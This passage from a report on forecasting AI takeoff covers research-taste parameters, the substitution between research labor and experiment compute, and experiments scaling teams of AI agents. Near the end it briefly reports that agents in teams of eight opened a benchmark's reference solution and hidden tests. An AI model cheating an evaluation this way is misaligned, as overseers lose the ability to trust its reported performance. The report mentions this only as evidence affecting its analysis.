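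Kwa defends the lack of a ceiling with two arguments. First, unlimited compute might let developers find, within months, algorithms that would otherwise take humans billions of years. Second, the ratio of labor to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the period in question, which is too little for the choice of function to matter much.

Most of Kwa's other simplifications slow the forecast down. Automation never quite reaches 100%, and the model has no separate research taste. Without taste, it is of little use for studying takeoff after AI has matched human researchers, and Kwa presents it as a model of when that happens. Its median date for 99% automation was 2032. Even without superhuman taste or complete automation of coding, ordinary growth in computing power and automation raised research output between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035 in most runs.

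Kwa also wanted to avoid depending on time horizons, which the AI Futures Model used to estimate how much effective compute it would take to fully automate coding. Changing one parameter, which describes whether each further doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model instead starts from a direct guess that AI had automated between a quarter and a half of research tasks by January 2026.

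### How the forecasts have changed

The AI Futures Model's forecasts start from the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Takeoff runs from there to superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, is ahead of the best humans by twice as much as they are ahead of the median professional.

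In December 2025, the model's median date for an Automated Coder, using Lifland's parameters, was late 2030. Lifland's own forecast was mid-2032, after allowing for errors in the model and possible data shortages. The median run took about five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, with a 26% chance of getting there within one year and a 43% chance within three. Lifland raised these chances to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Laboratories with abundant AI labor might also turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

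Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, expected an Automated Coder in late 2029. The model's website uses his parameters by default, a change that *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) announced in January.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030, mostly because time horizons were doubling about every four months, faster than either had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon required for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one.

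In August 2026, AI Futures Project added a forecasting method based on coding uplift. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028. The full model's median requirement is an uplift of 32. By the equations above, this gives a serial gain of 5.7 and, on fixed chips with a limit of 20, 1.8 times the experiment throughput. Even complete automation of coding would therefore less than double the pace of research unless taste also improved.

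The August revision also restored some of the delays that the December equations had dropped. The program now simulates the training run of the leading AI model, because a better algorithm doesn't improve the AI researchers until the company has trained a model that uses it. This made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another developer, also gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having to last at least six months, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen in sequence. Early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to raise both taste parameters. The median gain in AI taste went from 2.1 to 2.3 standard deviations for each year of progress at the recent pace, and the taste of a top researcher went from 3.7 to 4 times the median. With both changes, a year of progress at that pace multiplies AI taste by about 2.8 instead of 2.4.

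In November, less than three months after the forecast, METR reported that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the report that Anthropic had already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's figures that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive set, the August model had put the chance of a speedup that large by then below 4%.

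This was so surprising because, under the throughput formula with a limit of 20, coding labor alone could make research 1.7 times as fast only if it had risen about 22-fold. Kokotajlo estimated in August that it had risen twofold. The gap is even larger than this comparison suggests, because METR's figure is for overall progress, part of which comes from additional chips that AI coders don't supply. Either AI was already contributing a good deal through research taste, or the model underestimated what coding labor can do. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. In the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speedup, AI usually had better research taste than they had assumed. In the median case, its taste equaled that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

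Those simulations put the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speedup in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the authors now expect the milestone during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors put the chance of AI that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

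These dates depend heavily on treating taste as a single skill that improves quickly. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, split it into two skills. The first is judging which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which AI can practice because the larger run soon shows whether it was right. The second is judging whether a better score means that the AI is really more useful, which is much harder to check. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as Kokotajlo assumes for taste as a whole, expert-level AI arrives in June 2027. Assuming instead that the second skill improves by only half a standard deviation delays this by 20 months, to February 2029, without any change to the number of AI researchers, their speed or their chips.

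## How far can research labor replace computing power for experiments?

If nothing else limits research, a millionfold increase in researchers makes it about 16,000 times as fast when the parallelization exponent λ is 0.7, and 250 times as fast when λ is 0.4. If research also needs experiments, and extra thinking is a poor substitute for them, both figures can fall to 2 or 3. The elasticity of substitution σ between research labor and experiments can therefore affect a takeoff forecast far more than λ does.

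### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling follows from the CES function in the first section:

R = [γ × E^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Set labor L and experiment compute E to 1 today, and hold E there. When σ is below 1, L^ρ shrinks as labor grows. At ρ = −0.4, a thousandfold increase in labor takes L^ρ from 1 down to 0.06. With unlimited labor the term vanishes, which leaves

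ceiling on R = γ^(1/ρ) = (1/γ)^(σ/(1 − σ))

If the inputs have equal weight, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7, at σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) and 2^5, or 32, at σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2).

| Increase in research labor | Research input at σ = 0.71 | At σ = 0.83 | At σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

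In models that apply λ to the combined input, the ceiling on the pace of progress is even lower. At λ = 0.7, the ceiling is 3.4 times today's pace for σ = 0.71 and 11 times for σ = 0.83.

Faster thinking is still subject to the ceiling, because without faster chips it only increases research labor, L. In the scenario with 30 copies at 30 times normal speed, labor grew 117-fold or 324-fold, depending on how the modeler treats speed. With fixed experiment compute and σ = 0.71, those gains raise the research input by factors of 4.0 and 4.5, so the treatment of speed makes little difference here.

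The ceilings also depend heavily on the weight γ. If a company balances its spending well, γ should equal the share of its research budget that goes to compute, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* puts at about two-thirds. With that weight, the ceilings drop from 5.7 and 32 to 2.8 and 7.6.

### Evidence from factories

Before 2025, forecasters had no estimate of σ for AI research. Epoch AI instead used economists' estimate for US manufacturing, an elasticity of about 0.7 between labor and capital, and argued that a value this low would end a software intelligence explosion early. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculated that estimates of ρ from the wider economy, which run from −1.2 to −0.15, put the maximum speed of AI progress on today's chips between about 2 and 100 times the current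 pace.

Davidson doubted that these estimates apply to AI research. Economists typically measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies about twofold, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten. The true ceiling could therefore be higher or lower than the factory estimates imply. The data also cover only additional workers, not smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers surveyed for another project guessed that AI progress would be six times as fast, already above the ceiling of 5.7, if every researcher were as good as the best at their company.

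Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods. Charles Jones has suggested that this happens because people eventually invent production methods that suit the new mix of inputs. An AI company that suddenly had millions of AI researchers might be short of chips at first and then reorganize its research around abundant labor. Fast AI researchers might reorganize it in days or weeks. A shortage of compute would also stop progress only if every way to improve AI needed a lot of it, and some ways, such as building better software around a trained model, need few large experiments.

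Davidson's last test was whether the maximum speed implied by ρ is believable. If a laboratory got trillions of superintelligent researchers tomorrow, they could run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and optimize every piece of code. Davidson found a maximum below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, and therefore thought ρ most likely lay between −0.2 and 0. This range depends on giving labor and compute equal weight. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, a maximum of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.12. The test is also a judgment, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson acknowledged that a skeptic could accept a low maximum.

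He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10% to 40%, meaning at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on the same hardware. He expected a shortage of chips to matter little early on, because the curves for ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 stay fairly close until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But they already differ by a factor of three at a thousandfold increase, and acceleration can end long before research gets near its ceiling. With equal weights, a 1% increase in labor initially raises the research input by 0.5%. At ρ = −0.2, once labor has grown 900-fold, another 1% adds only 0.2%. With Davidson and Houlden's central values (λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25), this lowers the returns to research from 1.2 to about 0.5. Progress starts to slow when returns fall below 1, which happens when labor has grown only about fivefold. The laboratory with 900 times the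 labor would therefore be slowing down already, though it would still be working four times as fast as today.

### The years since AlexNet

A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the ratio of compute to researchers in AI has already changed enormously. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the compute available for experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude. The number of people doing frontier AI research grew by three or four orders of magnitude, or perhaps two after adjusting for falling researcher quality and the parallelization penalty. If compute and research labor were poor substitutes, one of them should have become nearly worthless during that period.

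On those figures, compute grew a millionfold relative to effective labor. If σ is 0.71 and the inputs have equal weight today, the formula gives labor 0.4% of the weight in 2012, and an unlimited supply of researchers would have sped up AI research by about 1% then. If the inputs instead had equal weight in 2012, compute would have 0.4% of the weight now, and doubling a laboratory's experiment compute would hardly help. Neither version resembles the actual history. Even at σ = 0.83, with equal weights today, unlimited researchers in 2012 would have raised the research input by only about 36%.

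Company spending is also evidence against a σ below 1. If σ were below 1, an input that gets cheaper should take a shrinking share of the budget. At σ = 0.71, if compute becomes a thousand times cheaper relative to wages, the ratio of compute spending to wage spending should fall sevenfold. But AI companies have continued to spend more on compute than on researchers.

Davidson found this persuasive against the simple version of the formula, which he took to need a ρ above −0.2. A lower value could still be right if better tools made each researcher so much more productive that effective labor kept up with compute. A more natural way to defend a lower value is to replace compute in the formula with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training run. That number has changed far less since 2012 and may have fallen, because frontier runs have grown about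 as fast as the total supply of chips, or faster. If effective labor rose tenfold while the number of large experiments stayed the same, then at σ = 0.71 labor's weight would fall only from 50% to 28%. Researchers would be somewhat short of experiments but still worth hiring, and companies would have to keep buying chips just to run the same number of large experiments, which does look like what has happened.

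The history since AlexNet is therefore strong evidence against a low σ between labor and raw compute, but much weaker evidence about σ between labor and large experiments.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

The changing mix of inputs can't reveal σ by itself, because prices changed enormously too. Whitfill and Wu compared the two. A company that wants the most research for its money will buy more compute per worker as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the size of its response depends on σ:

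ln(research compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per worker should rise by 41% if σ = 0.5 and quadruple if σ = 2. Whitfill and Wu used regression to find the value of σ that best fits this equation to data on DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024), with a separate constant for each company. They report 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, but these periods add up to only 25.

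The best fit for σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute, was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, labor replaces compute easily, and adding labor can increase research output without limit even if compute stays fixed.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run, because testing an idea at a realistic scale takes more compute as AI models get larger. To calculate this number, they divided research compute by the compute used in training runs and multiplied by a constant for how well small experiments predict large ones. This version gave σ = −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more frontier-scale experiments.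 Allowing for errors in the data raises the standard error to 0.42, which makes the estimate consistent with values up to about 0.7, the manufacturing figure.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Another way of calculating compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
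| Local wages used to isolate changes in price | 2.77 | 0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call the results of these checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 rather than above it. With equal weights, it implies a distant ceiling of about 330 times today's research input. The estimate for 2020 onward has a standard error of 0.67, so it is also consistent with a value below 1.

The main estimates diverge because the same purchases support different conclusions depending on whether compute is priced per arithmetic operation or per frontier-scale experiment. Each operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so many more that compute's share of spending rose, as happens when one input can replace the other. But frontier training runs grew faster than computing got cheaper, so each frontier-scale experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Companies paid the higher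 price instead of switching to labor, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace the experiments.

### What the data cannot show

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. In the second version of the model, each company could therefore always run a third of a frontier-scale experiment, so the quantity whose effect the regression is supposed to measure never changes. The equation fits 98% of the variation, but mostly because training compute appears on both sides of it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio varied a lot.

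Later data suggest a very different ratio. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final training runs, the ones that produced released models, took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The figures for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, were 22.6% and 12.3%. OpenAI therefore spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute, mainly for experiments and synthetic data, as on final training runs. The 1:3 figure presumably counted much of that work as training. An error in the ratio doesn't affect the estimates of σ if the ratio is off by the same factor every year. The new figures cover only about one year per company, so they can't show whether the ratio has changed over time.

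The other data are also rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. One reader calculated that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, whereas the company spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The regression also assumes that companies have already bought the cheapest mix of inputs, which is doubtful when they are doubling in size every year and can't hire or get chips as fast as they want.

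The first estimate in particular is open to doubt. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the regression should have left σ about the same, but it removed the whole effect. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive.

We would still learn little about fast AI researchers from a better dataset of this kind, because it would not distinguish between kinds of labor. Researchers who think 30 times as fast might replace experiments more easily than additional people do, even if people and compute are complements.

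### When can software progress explode?

Whitfill and Wu derive one condition for explosive growth when σ < 1 and another when σ > 1. The last column applies each condition to the laboratory from the first section, with λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and equal weights.

| Substitution between labor and experiment compute | Condition | Does the example laboratory meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β | Yes (0.7 > 0.5) |
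| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) × λ > β | No (0.35 < 0.5) |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | No |

When σ is above 1, labor can eventually replace compute entirely, so the condition for accelerating progress no longer depends on compute. At σ = 1, only the part of the research input that comes from labor grows. Below 1, the research input levels off, and progress can keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next proportional gain easier. If that were so, a fixed team of human researchers would eventually produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

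The condition for σ below 1 assumes that better software adds researchers but no experiments. Forethought's post disputes this because, if algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips, and so also run twice as many experiments. Both inputs in the CES function then grow in proportion to software efficiency, so the research input does too, whatever the value of σ. The condition becomes λ > β in all three cases, and the example laboratory meets it.

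Better software can make up for a limited supply of chips only if it helps experiments as much as it helps AI labor. Most experiments involve training models, while AI labor comes from running trained models, and the efficiency of training and running could improve at different rates. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power for experiments, is below 1, the input that improves more slowly limits how much the other can contribute.

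The argument also fails if experiments have to be as large as frontier models. More efficient software improves the laboratory's experiments and its frontier models in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-scale experiments it can run stays the same. The laboratory could avoid this by holding its frontier model's capability fixed for a while and studying that level of capability with less and less compute. Davidson also replied that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is hard to reconcile with a σ of zero, but it doesn't show that large experiments are unimportant, because the number of researchers grew over the same period.

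### Can small experiments predict large ones?

Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can learn what works in a huge training run from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, if researchers can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the frontier's size, a company can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold this multiplier constant, so it doesn't affect their conditions. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolation, a company could run more and more useful experiments without any new chips.

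Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Davidson, consider the evidence mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They conclude that if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible. Experiments might have to grow this way because small ones may reveal little about much larger scales. But researchers already use scaling laws, formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the performance of large ones, and further research might improve these predictions.

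Researchers first demonstrated some of the biggest advances in small experiments. The first runs of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used roughly 10^19 operations, or about an hour of computing on one H100 chip. So did the first runs of mixture-of-experts models, which save compute by using only part of the network at a time. Frontier runs in 2025 were about ten million times larger. These examples are favorable because a very large improvement is easy to notice at any scale, whereas the noise in a small run could easily hide an improvement that saves 3% of compute. Later researchers also probably needed bigger experiments to refine both designs.

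Compute can also matter because some algorithms save a larger fraction of it at large scale than at small scale. Part of the measured progress in software may therefore have come from moving to larger runs. With the stock of chips fixed, that part would stop even if researchers could test every idea with little compute.

### How much does research slow down with less compute?

Ho and Whitfill proposed testing the effect of compute directly, by giving groups of researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much software progress each group makes. No such trial at an AI company appears to have been published, so most estimates of the effect are still guesses. According to the survey that Davidson and Houlden cite, research with a tenth of the compute would keep 60% of its pace. The AI Futures Model's formula, with a ceiling of 20, gives about 37%.

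Those figures are for human researchers, who don't run on chips. Once AI does the research, a cut in chips also reduces the number of researchers. Suppose labor and compute have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, and an exponent of 0.5 applies to parallel labor only. A fivefold cut in chips then slows research by humans 2.2-fold (5^0.5). It slows a fully automated laboratory 3.3-fold (5^0.75), because the laboratory also runs a fifth as many AI researchers. Training needs chips too. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold cut to experiments, AI researchers and training together made takeoff about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times.

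Some forecasters tie progress to compute even more tightly. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) note that time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. From this they derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth would halve time horizon growth. But the derivation assumes that algorithmic progress comes from investment in compute, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. We can't test that assumption against the steady growth of those years, because research labor was growing too.

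The best experimental evidence so far comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test with plentiful thinking and scarce compute. It gave AI models and 24 human experts eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100, and the models' own thinking did not count against that budget. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code for all of them.

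The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the best human attempt on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. GPT-4, from 2023, was 0.03 times as efficient as the experts. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency relative to the experts has doubled about every three months.

If better judgment acts like additional compute, a 2.3-fold gain multiplies the ceiling by 2.3, so at σ = 0.71 with equal weights the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 13. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model as a rough exercise, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028.

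More thinking by the same model helped less. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Opus 5.0 write at least 200,000 tokens (word fragments) between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 is consistent with no gain, and the total cost rose by 53%. The model used the time in ways that could save compute, such as predicting results and listing conditions for stopping an experiment early. Researchers don't need to run an experiment if they can reliably predict its result. In a separate test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best model's error was about halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that random variation allows.

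These problems are a favorable case for replacing compute with thought. Each came with a fast, reliable score and needed only one chip, so nobody had to guess whether a result would hold in a run millions of times larger. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the compute efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, although the sample was too small for statistical significance. The models' compute efficiency at reaching a given score also improved much faster than their ability to reach higher scores. Their final scores relative to the experts doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of the recent acceleration. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature.

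The test measured compute in hours on one chip, so an efficiency of 2.3 means reaching the same result in less than half the time, not with half as many chips. Adding chips can't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the last.

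## What evidence supports the parallelization exponent?

Takeoff models set the parallelization exponent, λ, between 0.14 and 0.75. Multiplying research input by 1,000 makes progress 2.6 times as fast at the low end of that range and 178 times as fast at the high end. Very little of the range comes from measurement, and nobody appears to have run an experiment that gives similar research groups different numbers of people and times their work.

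### Values from growth economics

The values near 1 are mostly conventions. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues used λ = 1 for their main results and checked them at 0.75. They found that the number of researchers needed to keep doubling the transistors on a chip about every two years had grown 18-fold since the early 1970s. Effective research input therefore rose 18-fold at λ = 1 and 8.7-fold at 0.75. Ideas got harder to find at either value, so the result gives no reason to prefer one. Jones and Williams likewise put plausible values into a model of whether economies spend too little on research, and did not estimate the exponent from observations of growing research teams.

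Regressions on actual research output give lower values, with 0.02 to 0.13 in Besiroglu's machine-learning data and about 0.4 for the chess engine Stockfish. Such estimates tend to be too low because random errors in measuring research effort pull the estimated exponent toward zero. If half of the variation in recorded effort is noise, a true exponent of 0.8 would be estimated as 0.4.

### Studies of software teams

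In the debate over the slow-corporations argument, Greenblatt used an exponent of 0.4, treating it as about the harshest parallelization penalty in use. He believed the figure came from studies of software engineering but didn't name any.

The best-known figures on software team size come from COCOMO, a method for estimating software project costs that Barry Boehm published in 1981. For small projects of a familiar kind, the work in person-months is proportional to the program's length to the power 1.05, and the duration is proportional to the person-months to the power 0.38. The 0.38 describes how much longer big projects take than small ones, so it is a different quantity from the parallelization exponent of 0.4, despite the similar value. A program ten times as long needs about 11 times the work, 2.5 times as many months and a team 4.5 times as large. The larger team therefore produces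 code four times as fast, which implies an exponent on team size of 0.92.

Another part of the method comes closer to measuring λ, because it estimates how much extra work it takes to finish a project of fixed size sooner. In COCOMO II, the 2000 revision, finishing in 75% of the normal time takes 43% more work. The team must therefore be 1.9 times as large to work 1.33 times as fast, which implies an exponent of 0.45. Finishing in 85% of the normal time takes 14% more work, which implies an exponent of 0.55.

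Software engineering offers some support for values around 0.4 to 0.6, but only for up to about a doubling of staff on an already specified job. Boehm doubted that projects could finish in much less than 75% of the normal time, whereas an exponent of 0.45 would let ten times the staff finish in 35% of it.

Studies of open-source software disagree about whether λ is above or below 1. Sornette and colleagues (2014) found that output grew faster than the number of contributors, with an exponent of about 4/3, so doubling a group multiplied its output by 2.5. Scholtes and colleagues (2016) examined 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Both studies observed volunteers, who tend to join a project when it is already busy. A burst of interest can raise both the number of contributors and the work each one does, without either causing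 the other.

### Why headcounts mislead

Suppose that λ is 0.8 and a laboratory doubles its research budget. Salaries rise by 15%, so the money pays for only 1.74 times as many researchers. The new hires are 80% as productive as the existing staff, so research labor rises 1.59-fold and progress becomes 1.45 times as fast. An economist estimating λ from ability-adjusted labor would get the correct value of 0.8, but using headcount would give 0.67 and using the budget would give 0.54. If the remaining problems also became 10% harder, the budget estimate would fall to 0.38.

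These errors all lower the estimate, but another raises it. Companies hire fastest when their research is going well, so some of the progress that seems to result from hiring actually caused it. Eth and Davidson, like Tadepalli, avoid this problem by working with r, the returns to research, but r gives only the ratio of λ to β.

Many studies measure the average researcher's contribution, but λ describes the marginal researcher's. With a constant exponent, the next researcher adds λ times the average contribution, so at λ = 0.5, someone who joins a team of 100 contributes about half the team's average. If the exponent changes with team size, comparing very small teams with very large ones can fail to show that the last doubling added almost nothing.

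### What carries over to AI copies

Rising salaries and weaker recruits lower estimates of the exponent for human researchers, but they don't affect AI copies. New copies also need little training to join a project because, as Trammell notes, they can start with the same knowledge of it as existing copies and share code and experiment logs directly.

Coordination overhead carries over from human teams to AI agents, at least in part. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), the number of messages within coding teams at first grew roughly with the square of team size, the pattern behind Brooks's law. Two agents sent about six messages in total, and eight sent about 71. But as teams grew, each pair talked less and messages got shorter. The total leveled off within the range of team sizes tested, while there was still work left to divide.

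AI researchers may duplicate each other's work more than human researchers do. Trammell argues that a hundred Einsteins with the same biases might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr, though developers might eventually train AI teams to be more varied than human ones. Human data include penalties that don't apply to AI and may not reflect a larger penalty from duplication among AI researchers, so they set neither an upper nor a lower bound on λ for AI.

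### Experiments with teams of AI agents

The idea production function suggests how to get λ from an experiment with agents. If the size of the team stays constant, the time it needs to go from one level of technology to another is proportional to 1/R^λ, whatever the value of β. If one agent takes T₁ hours to reach a score and N agents take T_N, then

λ = ln(T₁/T_N) / ln N

Comparing scores after equal time doesn't work as well, because the last few points may be much harder to gain than the first.

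Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) provide the most complete data in *AIRA2*, a paper about a research system from Meta. They ran teams of one, two, four and eight agents for 72 hours on 30 machine-learning competitions from Kaggle, three times each. The score is the system's average percentile among human entrants.

| Team | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
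| 1 agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 agents | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 agents | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8 agents that share nothing | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Four agents got as far in three hours as one agent did in 24. Four times as many agents therefore gave an eightfold speedup, an exponent of 1.5. Going from four agents to eight raised the 24-hour score by only 0.6 points and did not raise the 72-hour score, so the exponent for that step was close to zero. The average exponent from one agent to eight was still at least 1. The standard errors are about 3.5 points, so a sizable gain from the last doubling could have gone undetected. The smooth curve that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to the data implies that eight agents reach the four-agent score about twice as fast as four agents do.

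An exponent above 1 probably means that the single agent used its time badly. It can't mean that parallel work is better than speed, because one agent working four times as fast could do the work of four agents in turn. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that the single agent got stuck refining one approach, while a team kept pursuing several.

The agents' coordination mattered as much as their number. Eight agents that shared nothing took 24 hours to reach the score that one agent reached in 72, which implies an exponent of about 0.5, and then hardly improved. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) describes a similar comparison on speeding up the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialized roles produced programs that ran in 2% to 28% less time than those from independent agents, and up to 34% less time than those from agents that shared experience without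 roles. In at least one case, then, agents that shared experience without roles must have done worse than independent agents.

Each agent in the *AIRA2* experiment had its own chip, so adding agents increased both labor and experiment compute. The results are therefore most relevant to models that apply λ to both inputs combined, such as the Full Takeoff Model. They provide little evidence about the effect of adding agents when the number of chips is fixed.

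*AutoScientists* (2026) reports separate figures for agents and chips. It projects that teams of two, four and nine agents would need about 26, ten and eight rounds of work to reach results of similar quality, assuming perfectly parallel work. The exponent falls from about 1.4 for the first increase in team size to 0.3 for the second, the same pattern as in *AIRA2*. In a separate test with a fixed team, experiments finished 2.2 times as fast on four chips as on one, an exponent of 0.56 on compute. That test did not measure how much progress the experiments produced.

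In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, scoring 21% higher on a programming-contest problem. They brought no gain on the task closest to AI research, which was improving the training of a small language model called nanochat. The agents also slowed down as their sessions grew longer, even when they could communicate. Teams that periodically discarded their session history kept improving for longer.

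Much larger teams have so far worked mainly on engineering. *Agensh* (2026) gave self-organizing teams of agents six hours to rebuild existing programs. On the document converter pandoc, one agent's version passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents' version passed 51%, and 1,024 agents' version passed 55%. Each doubling of the team added about 2.4 percentage points on average up to 128 agents and 1.4 points after that. We can't calculate an exponent from these figures without knowing how long one agent would take to pass 51% or 55% of the tests. It might need days, or it might never reach those scores.

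Anthropic has also tested teams of up to 100 copies of its Opus 5.5 model on 24-hour tasks, and *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that scores rose with diminishing returns as teams grew. OpenAI used on the order of 10,000 agents at once to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's researchers never tried a single agent, so it is unknown how much the team's size contributed.

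*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that efficiency per agent rises at first, which means an exponent above 1, and then falls as coordination overhead grows. The smaller experiments show the same general pattern. A constant λ fits none of these results well, and few of them concern AI research itself. Cheating also complicates the evidence, because a larger team has more chances to find material it shouldn't use. In *When Agents Coordinate*, agents in the teams of eight opened the reference solution and the hidden tests.

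### The tests Trammell proposes

Trammell suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers could see at what team size additional agents start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. They would have to separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. They could do this by starting each team from the same code and comparing how long the teams take to reach the same result.

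Much of what such an experiment needs already exists. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train the model to a set standard as fast as possible, and its records list each improvement in order. METR (2026) proposed using such records to compare the contributions of agents and people. A later METR study of the speedrun (2026) estimated very roughly that each further 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labor. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, describes two coding agents that spent two weeks on the contest's optimizer track. They used about 14,000 hours of chip time on 10,000 runs and cut the number of training steps from the human record of 2,990 to 2,930. Prime Intellect didn't vary the number of agents, but doing so while giving every team the same amount of chip time would isolate the effect of labor.

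Trammell's second proposal is to study the improvements that people have already found. If a recent improvement helps just as much when added to the original program, researchers could have found it at the start, in parallel with the others. If it helps only in combination with an earlier one, the two probably had to come in order. Suppose a record contains 20 improvements, found one at a time and each taking equally long, and the longest chain of improvements that each depend on the previous one has five. Even an unlimited number of researchers would still have needed a quarter of the time.

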